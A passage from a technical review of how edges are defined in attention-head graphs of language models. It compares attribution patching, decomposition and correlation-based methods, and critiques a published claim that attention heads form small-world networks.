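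Absolute strength does depend on the individual edges, because a sender with scores of +0.5 and −0.5 has a signed strength of zero but an absolute strength of 1. Among the Mary-and-John heads, Syed and colleagues found that edges from the name-copying heads had mostly negative scores and edges from the heads opposing them had mostly positive ones. The scores of edges from inhibition, induction, duplicate-token and previous-token heads centred on zero. Absolute strength would therefore give these earlier heads more weight than signed strength, which would favour heads near the output.

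These scores are subject to the same cancellation between positions as ACDC, and they can also cancel between prompts. An edge that scores +0.4 at one position and −0.4 at another gets 0 if one sums before taking absolute values and 0.8 if one takes absolute values first, so papers need to state the order.

### How well the estimates match patching

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with real patching in a small model that completes Python documentation. Agreement was weak ($R^2 = 0.27$), and EAP's estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. The worst outliers were all edges from the embedding. For these edges, the score changed nonlinearly as they interpolated from the clean signal to the corrupted one, so the slope at the clean end overstated the total change. An EAP graph may therefore exaggerate the embedding's role as a hub.

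Even so, EAP ranked edges well. On two of three tasks, it recovered manually identified circuits better than ACDC did. On the Mary-and-John task, only six edges outside the known circuit scored beyond ±0.25. Separating important edges from unimportant ones requires much less accuracy than estimating each effect. On the documentation task, running ACDC on the edges EAP kept improved recovery further, so EAP may be useful as a first filter.

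*Have Faith in Faithfulness* patched the edges of GPT-2 small one by one on six tasks. On every task, EAP-IG scores correlated above 0.8 with the patching effects, and EAP scores correlated less strongly. But EAP's ranking of all the edges was closer to the ranking from patching. EAP-IG identified the top edges better than EAP only for lists of fewer than about 50 edges, or 0.15% of the total. So EAP-IG is the safer choice for weighted statistics such as strength, but it has no clear advantage for choosing which edges to keep at a density of several percent.

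The paper's main warning is that a circuit can overlap heavily with a known one and still have low faithfulness, which is the share of the model's performance that remains after corrupting every edge outside the circuit. The smallest EAP circuit that contained 90% of the known Mary-and-John components had a faithfulness of zero. On a task that asks for a year later than a given one, the corresponding circuit reached 51%. One missing edge can be enough to make a graph with all the expected hubs fail at the task, and the edge from the embedding to the first MLP was often essential.

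EAP-IG still fell short of real patching on the Mary-and-John task. With the logit difference as the score, both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from real patching quickly passed 0.8.

### Top edges or a connected circuit

The graph depends on both the edge scores and the rule for choosing which edges to keep. Syed and colleagues sort the edges by absolute score and keep the top $k$. This can leave components with no incoming or no outgoing edges, so those components cannot carry information from the input to the output. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* instead starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge whose receiver is already in the circuit.

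Take two paths, one from the input through B to the output and one from the input through C to the output:

| Edge | Absolute score |
|---|---|
| Input → B | 0.9 |
| C → output | 0.5 |
| Input → C | 0.3 |
| B → output | 0.1 |

The top two edges are input → B and C → output. Removing dead ends leaves an empty graph, because B has no outgoing edge and C has no incoming one. The greedy method picks C → output and then input → C, which form a complete path but leave out input → B, the strongest edge in the table.

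The greedy method gives every component except the output at least one outgoing edge. It can therefore include a weak edge near the output because upstream components can be added only through that edge, and this changes which components have low degree. The method also affects clustering, because an edge that adds a new component never closes a triangle. If every edge added a new component, the result would be a tree with a clustering coefficient of zero. Top-$k$ selection doesn't have this constraint, so it can keep a triangle of strong edges that has no path to the output.

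Greedy selection still allows components with no incoming edges. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, EAP's 100-edge and 200-edge circuits for subject-verb agreement had no edges left after dead ends were removed. Of 1,000 selected edges, 807 remained for EAP, 916 for EAP-IG and 970 for EAP-IG with KL divergence. The largest of these graphs has 20% more edges than the smallest, so clustering comparisons should use the density after pruning. Neither this paper nor Syed and colleagues' paper reports degree distributions or clustering coefficients.

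### Hubs across prompts, methods and tasks

The best recent evidence on hubs comes from *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), which scored every head and MLP in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, separately for each of 1,000 prompts on six tasks. The paper defined each prompt's circuit as the top 10% of these components. A component's score equals its signed outgoing strength, so these circuits are in effect lists of hubs.

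The hub lists were consistent across prompts. In the median case, 88.6% of a prompt's EAP-IG hubs were also hubs in at least half of the prompts for that task. For relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves total attribution from layer to layer, the figure was 78.4%.

The hubs were much less consistent across methods. The EAP-IG and RelP sets for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, and the component scores had a mean rank correlation of 0.36. Two random tenths of a model would overlap by about 0.05, so the agreement is above chance but weak. The EAP-IG sets for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Changing the method therefore changed the hubs more than changing the task did, even though both methods are meant to estimate the effect of patching.

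Many of these hubs are MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLPs are about 4% of the components but made up as much as 41% of a circuit. In the two Gemma 2 models, they made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits. This may be because a whole MLP block is larger than a single head and can change the residual stream more. A graph restricted to attention heads would leave out most of the hubs in these models.

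The hubs were also not specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own EAP-IG components lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's components did. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLPs and three were attention heads, one of which was an attention sink.

These results depend on treating each MLP as one node. When Li and Subramani scored individual MLP neurons instead, the median share of recurring neurons fell to 3.9%. But the neuron circuits were more task-specific: the effects of removing a task's own circuit and removing another task's circuit differed by 29.4 points.

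*Beyond Patching* directly tests hubs defined by absolute strength. It ranked the heads of GPT-2 small and Pythia-160m on twelve tasks by the EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-IG-KL scores of their edges, then patched heads in that order. On the Mary-and-John task, the top ten heads by EAP-IG all belonged to Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit. A competing method that uses shared directions in the weight gradients of paraphrased prompts did equally well on that task. It also beat all three EAP rankings within the first ten heads on four of the six tasks in the main comparison. Because this method uses neither edges nor corrupted prompts, finding the important heads is weak evidence that a method has found the right connections.

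Edges seem less stable than components here too. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) observes that EAP-IG selects significantly different edges when given new prompts from the same distribution. Its variant, CEAP, was at least as stable as EAP-IG on four datasets. Different prompt templates for the same task activated distinct circuits, so the paper analyses each template separately. Seth and colleagues, however, describe EAP-family circuits as highly stable when the data are resampled. Their library scores components or neurons, so the two accounts may be compatible.

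### Decomposing a forward pass

Another family of methods splits what a component reads from the residual stream into the parts that each earlier component wrote. This is possible because the residual stream is a sum, and it uses neither patches nor gradients. These edges lie between structural and effective connectivity, because they measure what a connection contributed on a real text without testing what would happen if it changed.

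Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, developed UNPACK, a method of this kind. For an edge into a head, it computes how much the sender adds, through the keys, to the head's attention score for each earlier token. The edge weight is the standard deviation of these additions. If there are three earlier tokens and the sender adds 3 to each score, the softmax output doesn't change and the weight is zero. If it adds 3 to one score and nothing to the others, the weight is 1.41. For an edge into an MLP, the weight is the length of the sender's contribution to the neurons' inputs. The split into senders' contributions is exact only if one treats the residual stream's rescaling factor as fixed, although removing a component would change that factor.

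To test these weights, Chen and colleagues summed them over each component's edges to all later heads, and separately to all later MLPs. They then subtracted the component's output from the inputs of those heads or MLPs and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. Across five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the rank correlation within a layer between these sums and the drop in prediction quality averaged 0.72 to 0.86 for heads and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs.

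This tests outgoing strength, so it is direct evidence that hubs in this graph matter. Components in the same layer have the same possible receivers, which rules out layer order as the explanation. But the test covered only about five components per layer, chosen to span the range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. It also doesn't validate individual edges.

Which components were hubs depended on the type of receiver. Early components dominated the connections to MLPs, with the embedding as an extreme outlier. Late heads dominated the connections to other heads, even though they have fewer heads downstream of them.

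UNPACK can also trace credit for an answer back through the graph. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, the inhibition heads had a median rank of 1 among heads feeding the queries of the name-copying heads, and 10 among those feeding their keys. This agrees with path patching, but the ranking leaves out layer 0. When all heads were ranked, five layer-0 heads together received about 55% of the credit. On matched prompts in which no name repeats, those five received about 61%, while the share of inhibition head 8.6 fell from 1.5% to 0.6%.

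The paper compares the layer-0 heads to a bias term because they contribute about equally whether or not the task is present. But two of them, 0.1 and 0.9, are among the nine components that *Beyond Patching* classifies as universal, and keeping only the directions that those nine use raised the correct answer's score on all twelve tasks. Such heads will be hubs in a contribution graph for almost any text. EAP discounts whatever stays the same between its two prompts, so it can produce different hubs for the same model and sentence.

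### A head graph for the Mary-and-John task

In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) built a graph of attention heads from forward passes on 256 Mary-and-John prompts. They split each head's QK matrix into 64 perpendicular pairs of directions, so each attention score is a sum of 64 terms. From each sum they discarded the largest set of terms that added up to zero or less, which usually left fewer than 20 terms and often only two or three. The weight of an edge from an earlier head is how much that head wrote along the remaining directions.

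The tracing worked backwards from name-copying heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. At each step, it kept the smallest set of earlier heads that supplied at least 70% of the total contribution, and continued only from heads that gave more than half their attention to a single token other than the first. Under the 70% threshold, a receiver whose four senders supply 50%, 20%, 20% and 10% gets two incoming edges, while one with ten equal senders gets seven. In-degree therefore reflects how evenly the contributions are spread, and a receiver with one dominant sender looks poorly connected however strong that connection is.

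The graph of edges that appeared in at least 65 prompts had a distinct lattice in layers 7 to 9. Inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 and the three name-copying heads formed several parallel routes. The clustering coefficient could miss this kind of redundancy. If each inhibition head fed each name-copying head and there were no other edges, the lattice would have nine edges but no triangles, so its clustering coefficient would be zero.

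A stricter version, which kept only edges that appeared in more than 170 prompts, contained 21 heads. The backward search could have reached 16 of the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, and 11 of those were among the 21, for a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.69. Some of the other 10 heads may be errors, but the full trace also has highly active heads that the circuit lacks, such as head 2.8, which attends to the verb and feeds both 4.11 and 8.6.

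Franco and Crovella then removed or amplified the signal on individual edges. For almost all the edges they tested, removal lowered the logit difference and amplification raised it, and heavier edges generally had larger effects. Among the exceptions, removing some signals at the input of head 9.6 lowered its attention score as expected but improved the model's answer.

They also repeated the trace using each head's whole output instead of the selected directions. This graph missed most of the known heads, and its worst errors were in long-range connections between early and late layers. Wang's composition graph also compares whole heads and has prominent long edges. That graph isn't tied to a task, so the errors don't carry over directly, but they are a reason to check whether its long edges remain when one scores individual directions.

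## Edges drawn from similar activity, and the published small-world result

A graph of similar activity connects attention heads that respond similarly to the same texts. Its edges represent functional rather than effective connectivity, but it belongs in the comparison because the most explicit claim about the topology of language models is based on such a graph. In October 2026, Huang and colleagues reported that attention heads form small-world graphs, and that models that reason better have a higher small-world index.

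### How the graph is built

The texts are 400 questions from DRE-Bench, a benchmark of abstract puzzles with hidden rules. Half are from Level 1, where the rules concern attributes, and half from the harder Level 2, where they concern space. The nodes are attention heads, and the edges come from five steps:

1. Record each head's query vector at every token of the model's answer and average over the answer. This gives 400 vectors per head.
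2. For each head, keep the directions that explain 99% of the variation across questions.
3. For each pair of heads, find the combination of one head's directions that correlates best with a combination of the other's, then the next best, and so on. The results are the canonical correlations $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_r$, where $r$ is the smaller of the two heads' numbers of directions.
4. Add them up as $S = \sum_q \operatorname{atanh}(\rho_q)$. The function atanh gives extra weight to high correlations, turning 0.5 into 0.55 and 0.9 into 1.47.
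5. Connect the 25% of pairs with the highest $S$, without weights or directions.

The small-world index compares the graph with a degree-preserving null model. A query determines where a head attends, so the edges contain no information about what the head read there or wrote to the residual stream.

### The reported values

The loss in the table is the average negative log-probability per token of the correct answer, so lower is better.

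| Model or checkpoint | Index, Level 1 | Index, Level 2 | Loss, Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1.82 | 1.70 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.59 | 1.60 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.38 | 1.59 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.22 | 1.27 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 1.21 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Pythia-6.9B, step 4,000 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| Step 11,000 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Step 30,000 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
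| Step 65,000 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Step 71,000 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Step 113,000 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Step 143,000 (final) | 1.01 | 1.19 | 0.37 |

Within each group, a lower loss always goes with a higher index. But among the six models, loss also falls with each increase in size, and among the checkpoints it falls as training proceeds, so any property that grows steadily with size and training would show the same pattern.

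The texts differ too, because each model supplies its own answers. Huang and colleagues left out the two hardest levels of DRE-Bench because current open models often fail there, which makes their answers unreliable for this analysis. Early Pythia checkpoints may have the same problem on the easier levels.

The standard deviations over three seeds are hard to reconcile with the averages. On Level 2 they are 0.67 at the first checkpoint and 0.88 at the sixth, larger than most of the differences between checkpoints. Yet the averages on both levels rise without a reversal, which would be very unlikely with that much noise, so the published deviations may be on a different scale from the averages.

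The bigger problem is that 14 of the 26 index values are below 1, which means those graphs don't exceed their null and aren't small worlds by the paper's own definition. Pythia-6.9B's index rises toward the null but stays below it for most of training, and on Level 1 the final checkpoint exceeds it by less than 1%. All the data are consistent with the index rising with performance, but only the larger finished models fit the claim that language models are small worlds.

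Even an index well above 1 can be misleading at this density. In a graph that keeps a quarter of all pairs, efficiency can't exceed 0.625, because the other pairs are at least two steps apart. Random graphs of this size come very close to that limit unless many heads have few or no edges, so a high index has to come mainly from clustering. Suppose the heads formed four equal groups, with every possible edge inside each group and none between groups. Clustering would be 4 times the random value and efficiency 0.4 times, for an index of 1.6. That matches Qwen3-8B's index, although most pairs of heads would have no path between them. Huang and colleagues publish only the product of these two ratios, so readers can't tell how far their graphs are from this case.

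### The pruning test

Huang and colleagues support their claim with a pruning experiment, in which they set a share of a model's weights to zero. They first divided each graph into communities and gave every head two scores. The core score is the share of a head's connection weight that stays within its own community, and the bridge score is high if the weight is spread evenly over many communities. They measured a head's importance by how strongly the loss responds to scaling the head's output. In Llama-3.2-3B, 89% of the most important quarter of heads had a bridge score at or below the median, compared with 37% of the rest.

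They then pruned six models, removing fewer weights from heads and layers with high core and low bridge scores. At the same overall sparsity, the pruned models predicted ordinary text better than models pruned uniformly or with two existing ways of dividing the cuts between layers. The largest gain was in Qwen3-8B with 70% of weights removed by SparseGPT, a standard pruning method. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 20.1, compared with 25.1 for the better of the two existing methods and 30.1 for uniform pruning.

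The ablation is less favourable to the idea that individual heads matter because of their place in the graph:

| Qwen3-8B, 70% of weights removed | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform pruning | 30.1 | 71.1 |
| Head scores only | 40.1 | 97.6 |
| Layer scores only | 30.3 | 58.3 |
| Both | 20.1 | 52.6 |

With either pruning method, using the head scores alone was worse than ignoring the graph. The head scores helped only when combined with the layer scores, which average over all the heads in a layer and could reflect depth as much as topology.

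The pruned graphs don't look like small worlds either. Of the 36 index values reported after pruning half the weights, 34 are below 1. Graphs built from school mathematics, science questions or general knowledge gave similar gains, so whatever the scores detect isn't specific to abstract reasoning. The test shows that the scores contain useful information for pruning, but showing that this information is topological would require a control, such as shuffling the scores among the heads of each layer.

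### What the similarity score rewards

The main result uses only one similarity measure, which sums correlations instead of averaging them. Two heads with 50 directions each and canonical correlations of 0.5 throughout score 27.5, while two heads with 10 directions each and correlations of 0.9 score 14.7. The first pair is therefore more likely to receive an edge, although its activity is much less alike. The usual averaged version would reverse the order. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the sum depends on the number of directions, but they give no index values for the averaged version or for any other measure.

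If all canonical correlations were equal, $S$ would depend only on the smaller number of directions in each pair. The top 25% of pairs would then be all the pairs among the half of the heads with the most directions, and the other half would have no edges. No other arrangement of edges gives these degrees, so the index would be exactly 1.

Using only 400 questions adds to the effect. If two unrelated heads each kept 100 directions and their activity were normally distributed, their highest canonical correlation would be about 0.87 by chance alone, and keeping more directions would raise it further.

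The 25% density came from a sweep, where it gave a "consistent setting" for comparing model families. Without the index at the other densities, it is unclear how much the ordering of the models depends on that choice.

### Why correlation creates triangles

Suppose heads A and B have activities that correlate at 0.9, and so do B and C. Then A and C can't be unrelated. *When is correlation transitive* proves that for correlations $a$ and $b$, the third must be at least

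$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)},$$

which here is 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62. If A and C have nothing in common except what each shares with B, their correlation is $ab$, or 0.81. Any threshold below 0.81 then turns a chain of two relationships into a triangle.

Canonical correlations behave the same way because they are cosines of angles between sets of directions. If three heads A, B and C have equal numbers of directions, and every correlation between A and B and between B and C is at least 0.9, then every correlation between A and C is at least 0.62.

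A higher threshold helps only if all direct relationships are about equally strong. *Introduction to correlation networks* (Masuda, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a threshold of 0.5 correctly drops an indirect correlation of 0.4 but would also drop direct correlations of 0.3 and 0.4 elsewhere in the same graph.

Neuroscientists documented the consequences before anyone applied these methods to language models. *On the use of correlation as a measure of network connectivity* (Zalesky, Fornito and Bullmore, 2012) showed that correlation networks are inherently more clustered than random ones, and so more likely to count as small worlds. Hlinka, Hartman and Paluš simulated 100 randomly connected units in *Small-world topology of functional connectivity in randomly connected dynamical systems* (2012). They built a correlation graph from the activity, with the same 10% density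 as the wiring. Clustering was 0.24 in the correlation graph and 0.11 in the wiring, path lengths were similar, and the correlation graph's small-world index was 2.04. A degree-preserving null, the kind that Huang and colleagues use, reduced the bias in such simulations but did not remove it.

Defining edges by correlation also affects hubs. In simulations reported in *Making Large-Scale Networks from fMRI Data* (Schmittmann, Jahfari and colleagues, 2015), several nodes had far more edges in the correlation graphs than in the true network, and longer recordings did not fix this.

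Huang and colleagues cite Hosseini and Kesler (2013) for their degree-preserving null, but *Influence of Choice of Null Network on Small-World Parameters* argues against using that null on correlation networks. Hosseini and Kesler compared three nulls on correlations between the volumes of 90 brain regions, at densities from 22% to 50%. A null that matched the distribution of the correlations brought the small-world index below 1.2. They don't consider that null ideal either, because it doesn't preserve degrees. They also found that a few high-degree nodes make the degree-preserving null more clustered. If the attention-head graphs have very uneven degrees, this effect may help explain why so many index values are near or below 1 despite the upward bias.

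### Heads that share a layer

All heads in a layer share the same residual stream, and each head's query is a fixed linear function of it, apart from details such as position encoding. Suppose the averaged stream varied along only 50 directions across the 400 questions. Two heads with 128-dimensional queries would usually both preserve all 50, so every canonical correlation between them would be 1, whatever the heads did. Neighbouring layers also receive nearly the same stream, since each layer only adds to it.

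Layer order alone can produce a high small-world index. If every head in a 32-layer model is connected to all the heads in its own layer and in the four layers on either side, the graph has a density of 26%, close to the published setting. Its clustering is about 0.79, compared with 0.27 in a degree-preserving null, and its efficiency is 0.49, compared with 0.63. The resulting index is about 2.3, higher than any value in the paper. A suitable null for similarity graphs would swap only edges that join the same two layers, which preserves both the degrees and the number of edges between each pair of layers. In this example, it would leave the graph unchanged and give an index of 1.

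Li and colleagues do more to account for shared input, which they describe as the dominant artefact and which inflates correlations within a layer "by orders of magnitude". They measure a head's activity by the length of the vector it writes at each token. Their main measure then removes the part of that activity that varies with the length of the residual stream vector. This corrects for only one shared number per token, so heads that respond to the same direction in the stream can still correlate.

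The correlations still reflect the model's architecture after the correction. In Llama-3.1-8B, groups of four heads share their key and value weights. Heads in the same group had an average absolute correlation of 0.36, compared with 0.18 for heads in different groups of the same layer. This is encouraging as a check on the method, but it also means that some of the clustering in such a graph comes from the model's design.

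### What partial correlation changes

The partial correlation of A and C given B is the correlation that remains after removing what B predicts about each:

$$\rho_{AC \mid B} = \frac{\rho_{AC} - ab}{\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}} .$$

In the chain with correlations of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.81, the partial correlation between the two ends is zero, so the false edge disappears. Schmittmann and colleagues give an example of a network with 8 edges and no triangles. Its full correlation graph has 84 triangles, while partial correlations recover the original network. In their larger simulations, partial correlations estimated with a penalty for complexity usually came closer than full correlations to the true clustering and degrees, though networks with hubs remained difficult.

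Partial correlation is also biased. Zalesky and colleagues found that partial-correlation networks are inherently less clustered than random ones, so switching from correlation to partial correlation can lower clustering without any change in the model. Partial correlation can also create edges between independent heads. If heads A and B are independent and a later head C responds to their sum plus noise, with A, B and the noise having equal variance, the partial correlation of A and B given C is −0.5. This could happen often in a transformer, where later heads read from many earlier ones.

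Partial correlation also needs a lot of data. Computing it directly requires more observations than nodes, but Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads and Huang and colleagues' study used 400 questions. Li and colleagues use about 49,000 tokens, which would be enough to condition on all the other heads. In brain data from 136 people, Santucci, Jimenez-Marin and colleagues (2025) found that partial correlations matched the physical wiring better than ordinary correlations, but only after regularization, which stabilizes estimates from limited data. Without it, the match was much worse.

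### From similar activity to influence

A small-world graph of causal edges would suggest that heads work in tightly interacting groups and that a change in one group can reach the others in a few steps. A small-world graph of weight-based edges would mean that the model has channels that allow this. In a similarity graph, a short path from A to C through B means only that A's activity resembles B's and B's resembles C's. No signal has to travel along that path, so "efficient communication" misdescribes what the index measures here.

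Similarity graphs and causal graphs can have quite different edges. The name-copying heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 in GPT-2 small might well form a triangle in a similarity graph for the Mary-and-John task. They can't in a causal graph, because 9.6 and 9.9 are in the same layer. An inhibition head that changes where 9.9 attends has a strong causal edge to 9.9, but the two heads' queries need not be similar. In Llama-3-8B, same-layer pairs could make up as much as 12% of the edges in the published type of graph, and none of these edges could exist in a causal or composition graph.

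One also cannot infer the wiring from the small-world index, since Hlinka and colleagues obtained small-world activity from random connections. The small-world result therefore gives no reason to expect either high or low clustering in a graph of patched edges or composition scores. Pythia-6.9B would be a good model for measuring this clustering, because Wang has already mapped its composition scores.

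## Studies that apply two edge definitions to the same model

A few studies have applied two edge definitions to the same network. No published study seems to compute the same graph statistics under all four of composition, rollout, patching and attribution edges. Most existing comparisons are of single edges or heads. This limits what they can show about topology, because two graphs can have quite different edges but the same clustering, or share most of their edges but have different hubs.

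### Agreement between edge weights

Li and colleagues compared weight-based and activity-based edges most directly. Their weight-based edge is the sum of the Q-, K- and V-composition products, without normalization. Their activity-based edge is the correlation between two heads' output lengths, corrected for the length of the residual stream vector. They correlated the two kinds of edge weight over all permitted pairs of heads. A dash in the table marks a value that the text does not state.

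| Model | All layers | Early third | Middle third | Late third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | −0.03 | – | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.00 | 0.40 | – | −0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Over all layers, the weight-based edges explain less than 1% of the variance in the activity-based edges in every model. Even the highest correlation in the table, 0.40, corresponds to 16% of the variance.

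The two measures can agree within groups of pairs even when their overall correlation is near zero. Suppose two pairs of nearby heads have composition weights of 1 and 2 and activity correlations of 0.3 and 0.4, while two pairs of distant heads have weights of 3 and 4 and correlations of 0.1 and 0.2. The measures rise together perfectly within each group, but over all four pairs they correlate at −0.6. Something similar could happen in GPT-2 small, because the norms of its QK and OV matrices change with depth, and unnormalized composition weights change with them. If the values for each third include only pairs with both heads in that third, they cover 27% of the permitted pairs in this model.

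The comparison also treats a strong negative correlation as the opposite of a strong connection. If one head reliably suppresses a later head's activity, the pair could have a large composition weight and a negative activity correlation. That would lower the coefficient even though the pair is linked under both definitions. Li and colleagues give no null distribution for the coefficient, so it is unclear how much of the 0.20 or 0.40 would arise from depth alone.

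Two weight-based definitions agree much better overall, but not among the strongest edges. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the composition score with their projection kernel, which measures how far two heads' subspaces overlap. In GPT-2 small, a head's output weights span 64 of the 768 dimensions of the residual stream, and a later head's query weights span another 64. The method finds the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other, then the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to those, and so on. With $\theta_i$ for these angles, the kernel is

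$$\text{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i .$$

If two heads share ten directions and their other directions are perpendicular, the kernel is 10. For random subspaces of this size, the kernel averages about 5.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.11.

Over all 9,504 permitted head pairs, the kernel and the composition score have rank correlations of 0.89 for the query channel, 0.84 for the key channel and 0.87 for the value channel. Among pairs in the top 3% by either measure, the correlations fall to −0.25, −0.11 and 0.19. Part of that drop comes from the selection, since two normally distributed scores with an overall correlation of 0.88 would correlate at only about 0.2 among pairs chosen this way. The value channel's correlation is therefore about what selection would produce, but the query and key correlations are lower.

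A graph with 3% density contains only such high-scoring pairs. Under the same normality assumption, graphs built from the two scores would share about 57% of their edges. So two measures can look nearly interchangeable over all pairs and still give quite different sparse graphs.

Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, compared a new kind of causal edge with ACDC, EAP and two versions of EAP-IG. The comparison used two handcrafted multilayer perceptrons, with seven and eight hidden neurons, that classify points in the plane by quadrant. To test for an edge from neuron A to neuron B, Bleher shifted the input until A switched off and checked whether B's activity changed. These edges form part of a directed simplicial complex, which is a graph extended with triangles and larger groups of neurons.

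Because the whole network responds to the shifted input, these edges can run backwards or within a layer. The circuit methods can return an edge only if A feeds B directly, which is true of only 33% to 50% of the new edges. In 26 of 32 comparisons, the circuit method kept all of these direct edges. Plain EAP missed at least one on four of the eight input sets, ACDC and the KL version of EAP-IG each did so on one, and EAP-IG with the logit difference never did. Picking the same number of connections at random would keep all the direct edges at most 12% of the time.

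This is reasonable evidence that the methods agree in these networks, but it is only weak evidence about transformers. The perceptrons have no attention or residual stream, and at most 16 connections between their hidden layers, compared with 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small.

Chen and colleagues checked UNPACK's contribution-based edges in GPT-2 small against three connections that path patching had established for the Mary-and-John task. They recovered the link from inhibition heads to the queries of name-copying heads. They also recovered the link from previous-token heads to the keys of induction heads, with a median rank of 3 among earlier heads. Duplicate-token and induction heads had median ranks of 1 and 2 among the heads feeding the values of inhibition heads. The known edges therefore score highly, but the test did not measure how many other high-scoring edges would fail under path patching.

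### Degree

None of these studies compares the degree distributions of two graphs, but some of their results show how changing the edge definition can move edges from one node to another.

Across all 32 comparisons in Bleher's networks, the circuit methods kept 103 connections that the simplicial complexes lacked. Of these, 68 start at neurons that are inactive on every input in the set. A neuron that is already off cannot be switched off, so it has no outgoing edges in the complex. ACDC and EAP compare the original inputs with corrupted ones from other quadrants, where the neuron may be active, so they can give it outgoing edges. The same difference would appear in a transformer for a head that writes almost nothing on the original prompt but a lot on the corrupted one.

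Yamagiwa and colleagues drew the 20 strongest edges in each channel of GPT-2 small, once using the composition score and once using the projection kernel. The 60 composition edges connect 46 heads, 30 of which have no known role, and many of these are in early layers. With the projection kernel, the edges concentrate among heads with known roles, and many of the V edges end at head 4.7 or head 11.3, which would give those two heads a high in-degree. With only 60 edges, however, a small change in the cut-off can alter a head's degree considerably, and the diagram becomes much denser with 30 edges per channel.

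Li and colleagues also compared trained GPT-2 small with a randomly initialized copy. They describe the trained model's weight-based graph as varied, with hub heads that differ by depth, and the random model's graph as uniform. The largest edge weight differs by five orders of magnitude between the two models, but this mostly reflects the scale of the weights. Each composition product contains four weight matrices, so making each matrix 18 times larger would multiply the product by about 100,000 without changing which edges are strongest. A normalized score would remove this difference in scale.

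### Clustering and communities

Two studies each built two graphs from one set of recordings, so differences between the graphs cannot come from the nodes, text or activity measure. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, developed the method for language models. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, applied it to three Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 3 12B, using the models' answers to ten school mathematics questions.

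Both studies record the length of each head's output at every generated token. For each pair of heads, they then measure how much information the current values carry about the next ones. Redundancy is information that either head provides alone, and synergy is information that only the two together provide. Zhang and colleagues call redundancy "preservation" and synergy "composition", which is unrelated to composition scores.

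In a pair of heads, each head's current value carries some information about its own next value and some about the other head's next value, which gives four amounts. The redundancy score is the smallest of them. If they are 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 bits, the redundancy is 0.2 bits. The synergy score comes from a longer formula that starts with the information in both heads together and adjusts for what each provides alone.

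In every model that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues examined, the synergy graph had higher global efficiency and the redundancy graph had higher modularity. Zhang and colleagues report the same tendency, though it is less pronounced in Gemma. Both papers show the values only in plots. Zhang and colleagues describe no randomized graphs for comparison, and Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues describe none in their main text. Zhang and colleagues treat the graph analysis as auxiliary because it depends on how the graphs are built.

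The formulas alone could produce this contrast. Suppose two heads have unrelated activity, but one head's past gives 0.3 bits of information about its own next value and the other's gives 0.2. Their redundancy is zero because neither head predicts the other, but Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a synergy of 0.4 bits, twice the smaller amount. Unrelated heads that predict their own next values would therefore all have synergy edges to one another, which gives short paths and no separate communities. Redundancy requires each head to predict the other, so its edges behave more like correlations and tend to form groups. Heads in a real model are not independent, so the measured synergy may reflect more than self-prediction, but testing this would require a null model that preserves how predictable each head is from its own past.

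Efficiency also depends on the scale of the edge weights. If distance is one divided by edge weight, doubling every weight doubles the efficiency without changing the arrangement of edges. The two graphs' efficiencies are therefore comparable only if their weights are on a common scale. Zhang and colleagues mention a common normalization for visualizing the graphs, but do not say whether they also used it for the statistics. Modularity doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on relative weights.

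The best comparison of communities with causal evidence comes from Li and colleagues. They divided GPT-2 small's activity-based graph into communities using 100,000 tokens of general text, then checked whether the communities matched the seven roles in the Mary-and-John circuit. They measured the match with normalized mutual information, which is 0 for unrelated groupings and 1 for identical ones, and with purity, the share of labelled heads that fall in the main community for their role.

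| | Mutual information | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain correlations | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Corrected for the residual stream | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Randomly initialized model | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Shuffled role labels (average) | about 0.17 | about 0.66 |

The match is clearly better than chance, and neither the text nor the community algorithm involves the task. But a high purity score is easy to get, since a single community containing every head would score 1. With 26 heads in the circuit, the difference in purity between the trained and random models is only three or four heads.

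Depth could also explain some of the match. The inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8 and the main name-copying heads are in layers 9 and 10, so communities that followed only depth would partly separate these roles. Shuffling the role labels among all the circuit's heads also breaks the link between role and depth, so it can't rule out this explanation. A stricter control would shuffle them only among heads at similar depths.

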